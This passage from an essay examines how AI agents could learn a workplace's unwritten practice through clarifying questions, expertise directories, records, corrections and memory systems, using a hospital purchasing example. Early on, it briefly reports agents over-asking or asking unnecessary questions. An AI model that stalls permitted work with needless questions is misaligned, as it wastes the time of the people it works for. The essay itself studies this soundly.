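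Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions whenever they liked. Every task left something out, though the omission was sometimes harmless. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but asking in about half the sessions is not obviously too much when every task was incomplete.

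In the Upwork client conversations behind the SWE-Clar tasks, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start would still need a way to ask more later.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn is the work the agent does between a person's message and its next stop.

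When Claude Code stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to get diagnostic information such as test results in 21 percent, and to clarify a vague request in 13 percent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but warns that the model may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations because of privacy rules.

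Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, which suggests that most wrong guesses could be undone. But nearly half of that activity is software engineering, where a developer can often undo a change. The share may be higher for a purchasing agent, which sends emails routinely, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

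### Norms that leave no gap to notice

The head of purchasing wrote that the spending report was due Friday, and her message seemed complete, but the real deadline was Thursday noon. An agent using the rule would put the chance of a wrong guess near zero and miss the deadline. It would do the arithmetic correctly, but with a wrong estimate that it had no reason to doubt.

A newcomer can make the same mistake but has more chances to notice that something is wrong. The organizational researcher Meryl Louis argued in 1980 that surprises prompt newcomers to look for an explanation. If a colleague looks up on Thursday morning and asks whether the report is nearly ready, the purchasing officer learns that there is something to ask about. Newcomers with more experience elsewhere tend to seek less information after joining, which can make such gaps harder to notice. An agent trained on text about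 thousands of workplaces may have the same problem in an extreme form, with a plausible general answer to almost every question.

The experiments provide little evidence that agents detect norms of this kind. In *Ambig-SWE*, the shortened descriptions obviously lacked detail, and most models still failed to react. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting a list and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted it by ID without asking. Unlike "Friday", "organize" is vague to any reader. The freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar* are harder, but any programmer would know to ask a new client about inputs, outputs and exceptions.

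To test directly whether an agent detects a team's norms, researchers could give it pairs of instructions that look equally clear to an outsider. Insiders would understand one instruction in each pair differently from its plain meaning. An agent that asked about both equally often would not be detecting the norm. It could do better only by finding a clue in the team's records.

The most natural question for a newcomer is a broad one. A new buyer can ask a colleague, "Is there anything about this report that people usually get wrong?" The colleague may mention the Thursday noon deadline, even though the buyer had no idea there was a deadline problem. That question would not work in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where annotators remove three to five critical facts from each task and a tool that stands in for a person supplies a fact only if the question targets it directly.

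An agent can also state what it is about to do and let an insider spot the mistake. If the agent writes on Monday that it will deliver the report at three o'clock on Friday, the head of purchasing will probably see that this is too late. She only has to recognize that the plan breaks the convention, not think of the convention beforehand. Anthropic's data give this approach some support, because 32 percent of interruptions by Claude Code's users were to provide missing technical context or corrections that the agent hadn't asked for.

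Reading an agent's plans takes time. Suppose each plan takes 30 seconds to read, worth $0.50, and one plan in 50 would lead to a $200 mistake that the reader notices half the time. Reading a plan then saves $2 on average, before subtracting the $0.50. The benefit disappears if the agent sends so many plans that people stop reading them.

The hospital can also estimate the agent's chance of error from its past orders instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. If buyers had to correct three of the agent's first 30 orders for a ward, the chance of error on the next order is closer to 10 percent than to zero. That is above the 5 percent threshold in the kit example, so the agent should confirm its orders for that ward until the rate falls. The record includes only reported mistakes, so it will understate the agent's error rate in an office where people fix its work without reporting it.

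## How does a newcomer find out who knows what, and can an agent?

An agent that has decided to ask a question still has to choose whom to ask. The choice was easy for Ward 6's usual kits, because any nurse on the ward could answer. But suppose a firm that the hospital dropped years ago offers cheap surgical gloves, and the purchasing agent needs to know why the hospital dropped the firm. Perhaps one person among several thousand remembers. A buyer with two years in the office would probably know whom to call, even if she didn't know the reason herself.

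### Knowing who knows

The psychologist Daniel Wegner named this kind of knowledge in a 1987 book chapter, *Transactive Memory*. His early examples were couples. If one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows when the car needs servicing, each can use both memories by asking. A group can remember more than any of its members, provided each member knows roughly what the others know.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) compared the arrangement to separate computers that each store a short directory of what the others hold. The arrangement works only while the directories are up to date. Wegner (1995) divided the work into directory updating (learning who knows what), information allocation (passing new facts to the person who handles that subject) and retrieval coordination (planning a search around who is likely to know). An example of information allocation is a buyer who hears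 that the glove supplier has changed its delivery days and tells the colleague who looks after gloves, instead of trying to remember it herself.

Researchers look for three signs that a group has such a system: specialization (members know different things), credibility (they trust each other's knowledge) and coordination (they work together smoothly). Kyle Lewis turned these signs into a questionnaire for work teams in 2003. In *Transactive Memory Systems*, Argote and Ren (2012) explain how they reinforce one another. For example, a buyer who answers questions about gloves well gains a reputation for it, so colleagues bring her more news about gloves and her expertise grows.

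A newcomer can partly learn who knows what by noticing who gets the questions and whose answers people act on, but this takes time. Argote and Ren report that working together and training as a team are the most consistent predictors of a transactive memory system. The system also depends on particular people, so it suffers when they leave, and they cannot take it with them. Argote and Ren give the example of a market researcher who is good at writing survey questions. Her new team assumes she will also handle the sampling, which a colleague did on her old team.

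### Three strangers and a radio

The best-known experiments on transactive memory used radio kits. In 1995 Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught students to assemble part of a radio, some in groups of three and others individually, and later had them all assemble it from memory in groups of three. According to Lewis and Herndon (2011), groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure, coordinated better and did better work. This fits Wegner's theory, but training together also gives people practice in talking to each other, which might explain the results instead.

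Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky tested this in 2000. They trained some people individually, then gave them written notes on how skilled each member of their group was at different parts of the task. Groups that received the notes reportedly did as well as groups that had trained together, and better than groups whose members had trained individually without notes. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, a 2021 review of 64 studies by Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, also concludes that direct conversation isn't strictly necessary.

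This is encouraging for agents. It suggests that they don't know who is good at what partly because nobody has written it down, and the hospital could write a directory and load it. But the notes in the experiment were better than any directory a company is likely to have. They covered only three people, and the researchers had just assessed each person on the task the group was about to do. The participants had no reason to hide what they knew, and they could check the notes by watching each other work. A hospital employs thousands of people whose jobs change, and few managers would circulate a sheet that ranked their staff by skill.

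Lewis and Herndon report that both laboratory and field studies consistently link transactive memory to group performance. This makes it less likely that the radio results are due to the laboratory setting. In field studies, though, the causation could run the other way, since a team that does well may come to trust its members' knowledge.

A written directory can also hinder people who already know who knows what. Wegner, Erber and Raymond studied 118 people in dating relationships, who memorized material either with their own partner or with somebody else's. Without instructions, the real couples remembered more than the improvised pairs. When the researchers told each person which subjects to remember, the couples did worse than the improvised pairs, probably because the instructions clashed with the couples' existing division of labor. An agent is like the improvised pairs and should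 benefit from being told whom to ask about what. Experienced buyers might do worse if they had to follow the same list.

### Five sources for one date

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons work can be hard. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people.

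In their example, two companies have merged and a human resources employee has to determine some employees' service dates, from which the company counts their years of employment. The task may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the benefits plan administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and she has a deadline, so it matters whom she contacts first.

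Suppose the benefits administrator corrected the records after the merger, and the consultant takes a week to reply. An experienced employee would write to the consultant on Monday and call the administrator while she waited. An agent with only the handbook and the agreement could calculate an exact date from the wrong document.

Few AI benchmarks claim to reproduce the conditions of working in an organization. Barres and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the papers describing 522 prominent benchmarks. The papers for only 118 benchmarks (23 percent) claimed to include any of six organizational conditions, such as scattered information, divided authority or conflicting interests. The share rose from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026.

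Even these benchmarks rarely involve work with colleagues. Of the 66 that claimed to meet the condition concerning information, 25 give the agent conflicting sources to reconcile and 16 have a simulated user whom it must question. Colleagues hold what the agent needs in only 4. A test with one simulated user can show whether an agent asks, but not whether it can find the right person. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 benchmarks chosen because they looked organizational or were based on games, and found 19 in which colleagues held the knowledge the agent needed.

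These counts are approximate. The model was given only each paper's description, so it would miss an approval step or a colleague that the paper didn't mention. A second run on 40 benchmarks matched the first on 94 percent of the claims, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that it was correct. Still, the gap is too wide for a few coding errors to close. Barres and Barton also work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts' work for training and evaluating models and stands to gain if developers decide they need organizational benchmarks.

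TheAgentCompany, from 2024, is one of the exceptions. It places an agent in a simulated software company where it can message colleagues, and it interprets low scores on the messaging tasks as a sign that models lacked communication skills. The models it tested are now old. The simulated colleagues were also language models, which don't go on leave or forget to reply, and Barres et al. warn that nobody has settled whether such stand-ins behave enough like people.

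A useful test would give an agent the same task twice, once with all the information supplied and once with it spread among several people. The difference between the two scores would measure how much harder the task is when the agent has to get the information from people. The customer service benchmark tau2-bench made a similar comparison. When an agent had to guide a customer through the steps instead of doing everything itself, success dropped by 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and 25 percent for o4-mini.

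### Records that name the wrong person

In a real hospital, the agent would have to work out whom to ask from the records it can read. For the question about the dropped glove firm, the records might point to three people:

| Record | Whom it points to | Why that person can't help |
|---|---|---|
| Organization chart | The contracts manager | She took over the job three months ago |
| Authorship of the contract file | A clerk | He typed it up from somebody else's letter |
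| Message logs | The buyer who answers most questions about gloves | He wasn't there at the time, and colleagues double-check what he says |

The person who knows is a surgical nurse who tested the firm's samples. She doesn't work in purchasing and has always discussed gloves in person, so her name appears only once, in the CC line of an old email.

The agent could do better by looking for people who were involved when the hospital made the decision, rather than those who write most about gloves today. It could also check what happened after somebody answered a question. If people often then ask a second colleague the same question, they probably didn't trust the first answer. These are only clues, since the first answer may just have been unclear. It is also easy to mistake a person's position for their role in the work, as happened with the vice president who received 16 bug reports.

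Even the contracts manager is worth contacting if the agent asks her a different question. She can't say why the hospital dropped the firm, but she probably knows who had her job before. Newcomers ask "Who would know about this?" all the time, and it is much quicker to answer than the original question.

Software that looks for experts is older than language models. Sundaresan describes systems from the early 2000s that built directories of expertise from email records and document authorship. They responded to a common problem with directories maintained by hand. People stop updating them when they get busy, and colleagues then stop using them. If a tenth of a directory's correct entries become wrong every six months and nobody fixes them, only about 66 percent (0.9^4) will still be right after two years. Automatic systems avoid the manual updating, but they can only suggest who is likely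 to know something. That person still has to pass the knowledge on, usually in conversation.

The Text Retrieval Conference, a series of competitions for search software, tested this kind of system between 2005 and 2008. Each system received an organization's documents and a topic, and had to rank people by their likely expertise. In the first year the organization was the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, and the correct answers were the members of its official working group on each topic. A system could therefore score well by reconstructing the organization chart. In 2007 the documents came from CSIRO, the Australian national research agency, and staff who communicated its science to the public named the experts. Their answers were closer to what an insider would say, though they may have named the scientists who were good at talking to outsiders.

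Some entries in an agent's directory can name a role instead of a person. Argote and Ren note that routines suffer less from turnover than transactive memory does, because the steps don't depend on who performs them. An entry that lists "the infection-control nurse on duty" stays correct when the nurse changes jobs. An entry about the glove firm that was dropped has to name a person, so it will be wrong once that person leaves.

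### A directory kept by assistants

Sundaresan's Hivemind lets employees' AI assistants query each other's notes. It is partly a proposal for keeping a directory of who knows what up to date without anyone maintaining it. Every day, the assistants of colleagues who have agreed to connect exchange lists of subject names, along with alternative names suggested by a language model. If Alice's assistant asks Bob's about something that isn't in Bob's notes, Bob's assistant may refer it to Carol's.

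Sundaresan tested a prototype in nine scripted scenarios, with three invented colleagues on a single computer, and it passed all nine. In one, the prototype found the answer to Alice's question about a "compound registry" in notes that Bob had filed under "drug-discovery". In another, it kept Carol's private notes private. Sundaresan wrote the test data himself, had no real users, and did not compare the prototype with anything else. He presents the results only as evidence that the design works as specified.

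Hivemind covers only part of what Wegner described. It updates the directory, but doesn't pass new facts to the person who should have them or show how far to trust a source. It would also be least useful to newcomers. To keep control in employees' hands, it has no list of people to browse, so a new employee starts with no connections and cannot find people she doesn't know. A mentor could introduce her to a few colleagues in her first week. No number of connections would help the buyer find the surgical nurse, because the assistants store only what came up while people were working with them.

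### What colleagues know about the agent

Transactive memory has to work in both directions, so the hospital's staff also need to know what the agent knows. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (Brandon and Hollingshead, 2004) proposes that such a system works best when members' beliefs about each other are accurate, shared, and acted on. If half the buyers believe the agent tracks suppliers' delivery days and the other half believe a colleague does, some will report changes to the agent and others to the colleague, and neither will have a complete list.

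People learn what a colleague is good at from her answers and from the questions she passes on to others. An agent gives fewer of these signals because it may answer a question about glove contracts as fluently as one about office supplies. An average accuracy score doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent gets 97 percent of routine orders right and 62 percent of unusual ones, and four orders in five are routine. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent (0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62). A buyer who knows only that figure will check too many routine orders and too few unusual ones.

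The agent therefore needs a more detailed entry in the staff directory than a human employee does. The entry should list which records the agent can read, how often buyers have had to correct it on each type of order, which kinds of news people should send it, and who is responsible for it. A buyer's reputation usually changes slowly enough for colleagues to keep up, but the agent's abilities can change overnight when the developer replaces the model or somebody withdraws its access to a database. Whoever makes the change should update the entry the same day.

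## Can an agent learn local practice by watching people or reading past work?

Asking takes up somebody's time, and it works only if the newcomer knows there is something to ask. A new buyer also learns a lot without asking, by hearing the buyer at the next desk phone a ward, seeing which orders he sends first, and doing the same. An agent can't sit beside a colleague, but the hospital could give it recordings of people at work, records of finished work, or corrections from the buyers who check its orders.

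### What newcomers learn by watching

Ostroff and Kozlowski (1992), in *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process*, surveyed 151 newcomers at various organizations after about 17 weeks on the job and again several months later. The newcomers relied most on watching other people, followed by asking coworkers and supervisors. Those who watched and experimented more also rated their own job knowledge higher. Most of this research relies on such self-ratings.

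Watching works best for people who are already doing some of the work. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger described apprentices who start with small, useful, low-risk tasks. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. They learned how a finished pair of trousers fits together before anyone let them cut cloth, where a mistake is much more serious. Midwives in Yucatán learned over many years with very little teaching, often by growing up around a relative who did the work.

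*Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a page of extracts, counts four of the book's five apprenticeships as successes and the fifth, that of meat cutters, as a failure. Supermarkets put these apprentices at the wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the experienced cutters at work. Wrapping was a small, useful task, but it taught them little about cutting. An agent that receives only approved orders to send is in a similar position, because it sees what the buyers decided but not how they decided it.

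Collins's laser study suggests that it also matters who the newcomer learns from. Nobody in the study succeeded from written sources alone, and *The TEA Set*, his 1974 paper on it, reports that scientists also failed when their informant was a go-between who had not built a laser. Some failed even after long contact with a successful builder, and they could not tell whether they had learned enough until they tried to make the laser work. A manual by a consultant who interviewed the buyers but never placed an order might have the same weakness as the go-between, and the hospital would find out only by having an agent use it.

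### From traces to usable knowledge

Each source of traces needs work before an agent can use it. The table shows the usual steps.

| Step | Screen recordings | Records of past work | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Log of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots | Export of tickets, orders, reviews or merged changes to code | The insider's fix, saved next to what the agent did |
| Filtering | Removal of passwords, private messages and idle time | Selection of recent, successful work | Removal of typos and one-off preferences |
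| Extraction | Each action paired with the screen the person saw | Good examples, or a rule that fits many cases | A rule about the step where the agent went wrong |
| Use | Mostly training | Retrieval or training | Mostly retrieval |

With retrieval, the agent has to find the right note at the right moment, a problem that training avoids. But a buyer can correct a bad note in a minute, while a lesson stored in the model's weights is hard to find and harder to remove.

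### Learning from the best workers' chats

The best evidence that a model can pick up experienced workers' habits from records comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during chats. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant's developer had trained it on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer.

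The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled workers, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

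The less skilled workers' messages also became more like those of the top performers. When a software failure took the assistant offline, people who had used it still did better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned something themselves. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, which a newcomer might not see for a year but which appear many times in the chats of thousands of colleagues.

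The comparison between earlier and later users is fairly convincing, although it is weaker than a randomized experiment. It is less clear that the result applies to an agent working alone, because in this study a person read every suggestion before the customer did. The company could also measure whether a chat had gone well, so the developer knew which chats to imitate. The hospital's records contain thousands of orders but hardly ever show whether an order was good, and a model trained on all of them would learn the buyers' bad habits too. The top performers received no extra pay for chats that helped their colleagues catch up, which resembles the complaint of the Chinese workers whose employers asked for their skills.

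Software projects keep better records, because each saved change shows what somebody altered and often links to the problem it solved. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent tools to search a project's recent changes and the linked problem reports, along with summaries of the parts of the code that change most. The agent got better at finding the code it needed to fix. Developers have similar local knowledge, such as where a certain kind of bug usually turns up.

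Unlike the merged change, a code review shows what the developer first proposed and what a maintainer objected to, often with a reason. If a maintainer has written "please don't call the supplier's system directly" on eleven changes by different people, it is probably a project rule. A program could collect review comments, discard those about a single typo, group the rest and propose a rule for a maintainer to confirm or reject.

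### One order log, two rules

Most offices have no equivalent of code review. The hospital's order log shows which supplier a buyer chose, but not why she chose it, which others she considered, or what she agreed with a ward over the phone. If a buyer leaves an "urgent" order until the next morning because she knows it can wait, the log looks the same as if she had forgotten it.

Suppose the agent reads the log to learn when buyers order gloves from the usual firm and when they order from a more expensive backup.

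| Day and time | Cartons | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 | 10 | Usual |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | 6 | Usual |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | 8 | Usual |
| Friday, 13:00 | 26 | Backup |
| Friday, 14:00 | 24 | Backup |
| Friday, 15:30 | 30 | Backup |

All six orders fit the rule that orders of more than 20 cartons go to the backup firm. They also fit the rule that orders placed on Friday afternoon go there, because the wards stock up before the weekend and the Friday orders are therefore the large ones. The buyers follow the Friday rule, since the usual firm stops taking orders at noon on Fridays.

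The two rules lead to different decisions on orders that the log doesn't contain:

| New order | Rule about size | Rule about Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cartons on a Tuesday | Backup firm | Usual firm |
| 5 cartons on a Friday at 14:00 | Usual firm | Backup firm |

If the backup firm charges $3 more per carton, an agent that learned the rule about size would waste $90 on the Tuesday order. It would also send the small Friday order to a firm that is no longer taking orders, and the ward could run out of gloves over the weekend.

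A longer log would help only if it included an exception, such as a large order on a Tuesday. Six hundred orders with the same pattern would make the agent more confident but give it no more reason than six to prefer one rule to the other. It should write down at least two rules that fit, search the records for an order that fits only one of them, and ask a buyer if it finds none. A buyer can easily answer "Do you use the backup firm for large orders or for Friday afternoons?", and the agent could not have thought of the question without reading the log.

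### Recording the screen

A screen recording captures more than an order log does. It might show a buyer opening the backup firm's page, checking the clock, or typing a message to the usual firm and deleting it. The deleted message is evidence of an option she rejected, and it would not appear in any finished record.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such recordings can train an agent to use a computer. People recorded more than 22,000 tasks on their own computers, using over 200 applications and websites. Software merged thousands of mouse movements into actions such as "click Save". It then paired each action with a screenshot from just before the mouse began to move, because a later one, with the pointer already over the button, would have shown the agent where to click.

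The recordings did not include people's reasons, so a language model wrote a line of reasoning for each step afterwards. This helps a model learn to plan its next click, but it is risky for learning local practice. Given the Friday orders, a model could write "this is a large order, so I will use the backup firm," and training would then teach the wrong rule as if it were the buyer's own reason.

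Meta tried to collect such recordings from its own staff in 2026. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which relays memos seen by Reuters, the company's Model Capability Initiative would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Meta said that its models struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts and needed examples from real people. It promised not to use the data to judge anyone's performance. At the time, it was preparing to lay off 10 percent of its workforce.

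The program covered employees and contingent workers in the United States and ran in approved applications such as Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code. Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'* reports that the top-rated comment on the internal announcement asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop.

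More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the program (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). They feared it would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

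Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could open the recorded data, including private conversations. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that Meta switched the program off within hours. Bosworth had earlier assured a security engineer that the data was "tightly controlled". Meta describes the program as suspended and says participation would be optional if it returned, which it had not done as of mid-September.

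It is unclear whether the recordings were useful. According to a Business Insider report relayed by NDTV, a Meta manager said in July that the company had not trained its latest models on them, while Bosworth said the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained how it used the data.

Even a successful program of this kind might teach an agent little about local practice. Any competent outsider can already choose from a dropdown menu. The local knowledge is in the chats, drafts and private messages, which employees least want an employer to record. People who know that software is recording them may also follow the official procedure more closely than usual, so the recording would omit the workarounds that a newcomer most needs. In a hospital, the recordings would also capture patients' details.

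A narrower recording would avoid some of these objections. A buyer could record herself handling ten glove orders, explain her reasons aloud as she worked, and delete anything she didn't want to share. This would produce far less data than Meta wanted, but it would include her reasons.

### Corrections from people who work with the agent

According to iTnews, Bosworth also wanted Meta's agents to notice when employees stepped in and to learn from it. A correction is a much smaller trace than a day's recording, but it shows exactly where the agent's idea of the job differs from an insider's.

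Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an agent gains from corrections. Their agent served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks from tau-bench. It could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended in exactly the correct state. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with its own. It then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which software saved outside the model for later attempts. The agent attempted every task four times.

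Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4 to 17.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. The agent could search the policy documents with or without the corrections, so the corrections added something it had not managed to get from the documents. Each model also did better with rules the other had written than with no rules, which is a more complete transfer of lessons than a human newcomer can make.

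The agent improved when it repeated a task. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 22 without them, and 48 on the fourth. By the last tasks of the first round, the agent had rules from most of the others, but they made little difference. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because the bank's tasks have little in common. The results therefore show that corrections can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but not that it comes to understand how the bank works.

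The agent also retained lessons less reliably than a good clerk would. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time. The corrections were always complete and correct, which is rare in an office. Each figure comes from a single run, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

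In the hospital, staff would mostly correct the agent without explaining why. Suppose the agent has learned the rule about size and sends Tuesday's 30 cartons to the backup firm. A buyer notices and changes the order to the usual firm. The agent can now reject the rule about size, but the change also fits a rule that large orders go to the backup firm except on Tuesdays. If the ordering screen asks the buyer for a reason and she types "backup is only for after noon on Fridays", the agent has the rule it needs.

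## Can an agent's accumulated memory take the place of years on the job?

The buyer's rule about Friday afternoons helps the agent only if it still has the rule next month, finds it at the right moment and drops it when the supplier changes its hours. An employee with ten years on the job has done this with thousands of facts, though it isn't obvious how much better those years have made her at her work.

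### What years on the job give people

*Organizational tenure and job performance* (Ng and Feldman, 2010) combined 350 studies of 249,841 people. Employees who had been with an organization longer generally did their core tasks better and did more to help beyond them, but they were also somewhat more prone to aggressive behavior and to absence for reasons other than illness. The link between tenure and performance weakened as tenure grew. Part of the link may exist because weak performers are more likely to leave or lose their jobs. According to *Long job tenure doesn't mean better performance* (Kapel, 2013), a later study by Ng and Feldman found no meaningful correlation between time in the same job and performance.

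Some heart surgeons work at several hospitals at once, which allows a closer look. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) studied more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. These surgeons took their skill with them but worked with different nurses, technicians and equipment in each place.

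For each operation, Huckman and Pisano counted how many bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, at that hospital and elsewhere, and adjusted for how ill the patient was. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between surgeons) in operations at the same hospital was associated with an 18.9 percent lower predicted risk of death, or about a third of a percentage point on a risk of 1.8 percent. A similar increase at other hospitals was associated with almost no change.

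The surgeon and the staff may have learned each other's habits. A surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may also be able to insist on its best anesthesiologists. Huckman and Pisano measured this influence by the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Once they included it, the difference between practice at the same hospital and elsewhere was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). They concluded that familiarity and influence both play a part. The final version of their paper was published in 2006 as *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*.

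Both explanations involve more than the surgeon's own knowledge, since the staff also know her and the hospital values her. The study measured a surgeon's operations over three months rather than her years of service, so some of what looks like long experience may depend on recent work with the same people.

### How an agent's memory works

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a glove order to the usual firm at two o'clock on a Friday. Agent memory can turn this mistake into a lesson in six steps:

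1. Record: software saves the order, the agent's actions and the replies it received.
2. Judge: a buyer, an automatic check or a language model decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the firm replies that it will process the order on Monday, so the attempt failed.
3. Extract: a model writes a lesson, such as "After noon on Fridays, order gloves from the backup firm."
4. Store: software saves the lesson, ideally with its date and source.
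5. Retrieve: on a later Friday, a search finds the lesson and loads it into the context window.
6. Revise or delete: when the usual firm extends its hours to three o'clock, somebody or something has to change the lesson.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey published in October, proposes judging memory by whether it improves what an agent does later, not only by what it retrieves. A lesson helps only if it remains in the store, comes up in the search, affects the agent's decision and improves the result. For example, if a lesson survives 95 percent of the time, the search finds it 80 percent of the time, the agent follows it 90 percent of the time, and it is right 90 percent of the time, it helps on about 62 percent of the occasions when it should (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

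### A playbook and a store of lessons

One simple design has a model rewrite all its notes after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that a rewrite can erase most of the notes. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps such as email, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without any notes.

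Their own system, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate entries and updates only the relevant ones. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. A language model plays three roles. As generator, it does the task and marks which entries were useful. As reflector, it reads the record of the task and identifies what went right or wrong. As curator, it writes new entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook. The software also merges entries that have nearly the same meaning, either after each update or when the playbook gets too long.

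Zhang and colleagues report that an agent averaged 42.4 percent on AppWorld without ACE and up to 17.1 points more with it. ACE achieved this using only feedback from running the tasks, without access to correct answers. They argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with short summaries. This seems to conflict with *SkillsBench*, in which comprehensive documentation hardly helped. ACE's entries came from the agent's own attempts at similar tasks, so they may have contained more of what it needed and less of what it already knew.

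*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons in a searchable store instead of a single playbook. After each task, a language model reads the record and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then saves a strategy to repeat after a success or a mistake to avoid after a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. For a new task, the system finds past experiences similar in meaning and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

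| Step | ACE | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Signals from running the task, such as error messages | A model's verdict |
| Extract | One role finds the lesson and another writes the entry | Several lessons from each attempt |
| Store | One playbook with counters | Separate lessons with titles |
| Retrieve | The agent works with the playbook in its context window | The search adds the lessons from similar tasks |
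| Revise or delete | Updates entries and merges duplicates | Only adds lessons |

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5 percent of tasks without memory and 48.8 percent with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank raised the other two models' scores by 7.2 and 4.6 points. With other kinds of memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 42.1 percent using records of whole past attempts and 44.1 percent using procedures taken only from successes. The agent started with an empty memory and did the tasks in sequence, so it must have used lessons from earlier tasks on later ones. But the tasks came from a handful of websites, so these lessons were easier to reuse than they would be across a whole hospital.

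### Learning from a verdict alone

Tablan and colleagues also tested their bank agent without corrections. After each conversation, it learned only whether it had succeeded and had to work out the lesson. After a failure, it could write down what to avoid but not what to do instead. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4 to 10.3 percent without corrections, compared to 17.0 percent when it received them.

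Without memory, Mistral Large failed every attempt at 84 of the 97 tasks. With verdicts alone it solved 5 of these at least once, and with corrections it solved 22. But after solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88 percent of the time with verdicts, compared with 65 percent with corrections. The verdicts mainly helped it repeat solutions it had found on its own.

The agent could save lessons only after a conversation had ended, which kept its mid-conversation guesses out of the store. It also could not weaken a rule that came from a verified answer. This protects good rules from bad later lessons, but it would make a rule hard to retire if the bank changed its policy, which never happened during the experiment.

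Tablan and colleagues then froze each model's store and gave it to the other model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, better than it had while building its own store. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral Large's rules. The comparison favors borrowing, because the borrowed stores were complete from the start and the tasks were the same ones the rules had come from. Still, it suggests that the hospital could change models without losing its notes. But Tablan and colleagues also cite a study in which a model given another model's memory sometimes did worse than it did with none.

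### An exam for an experienced colleague

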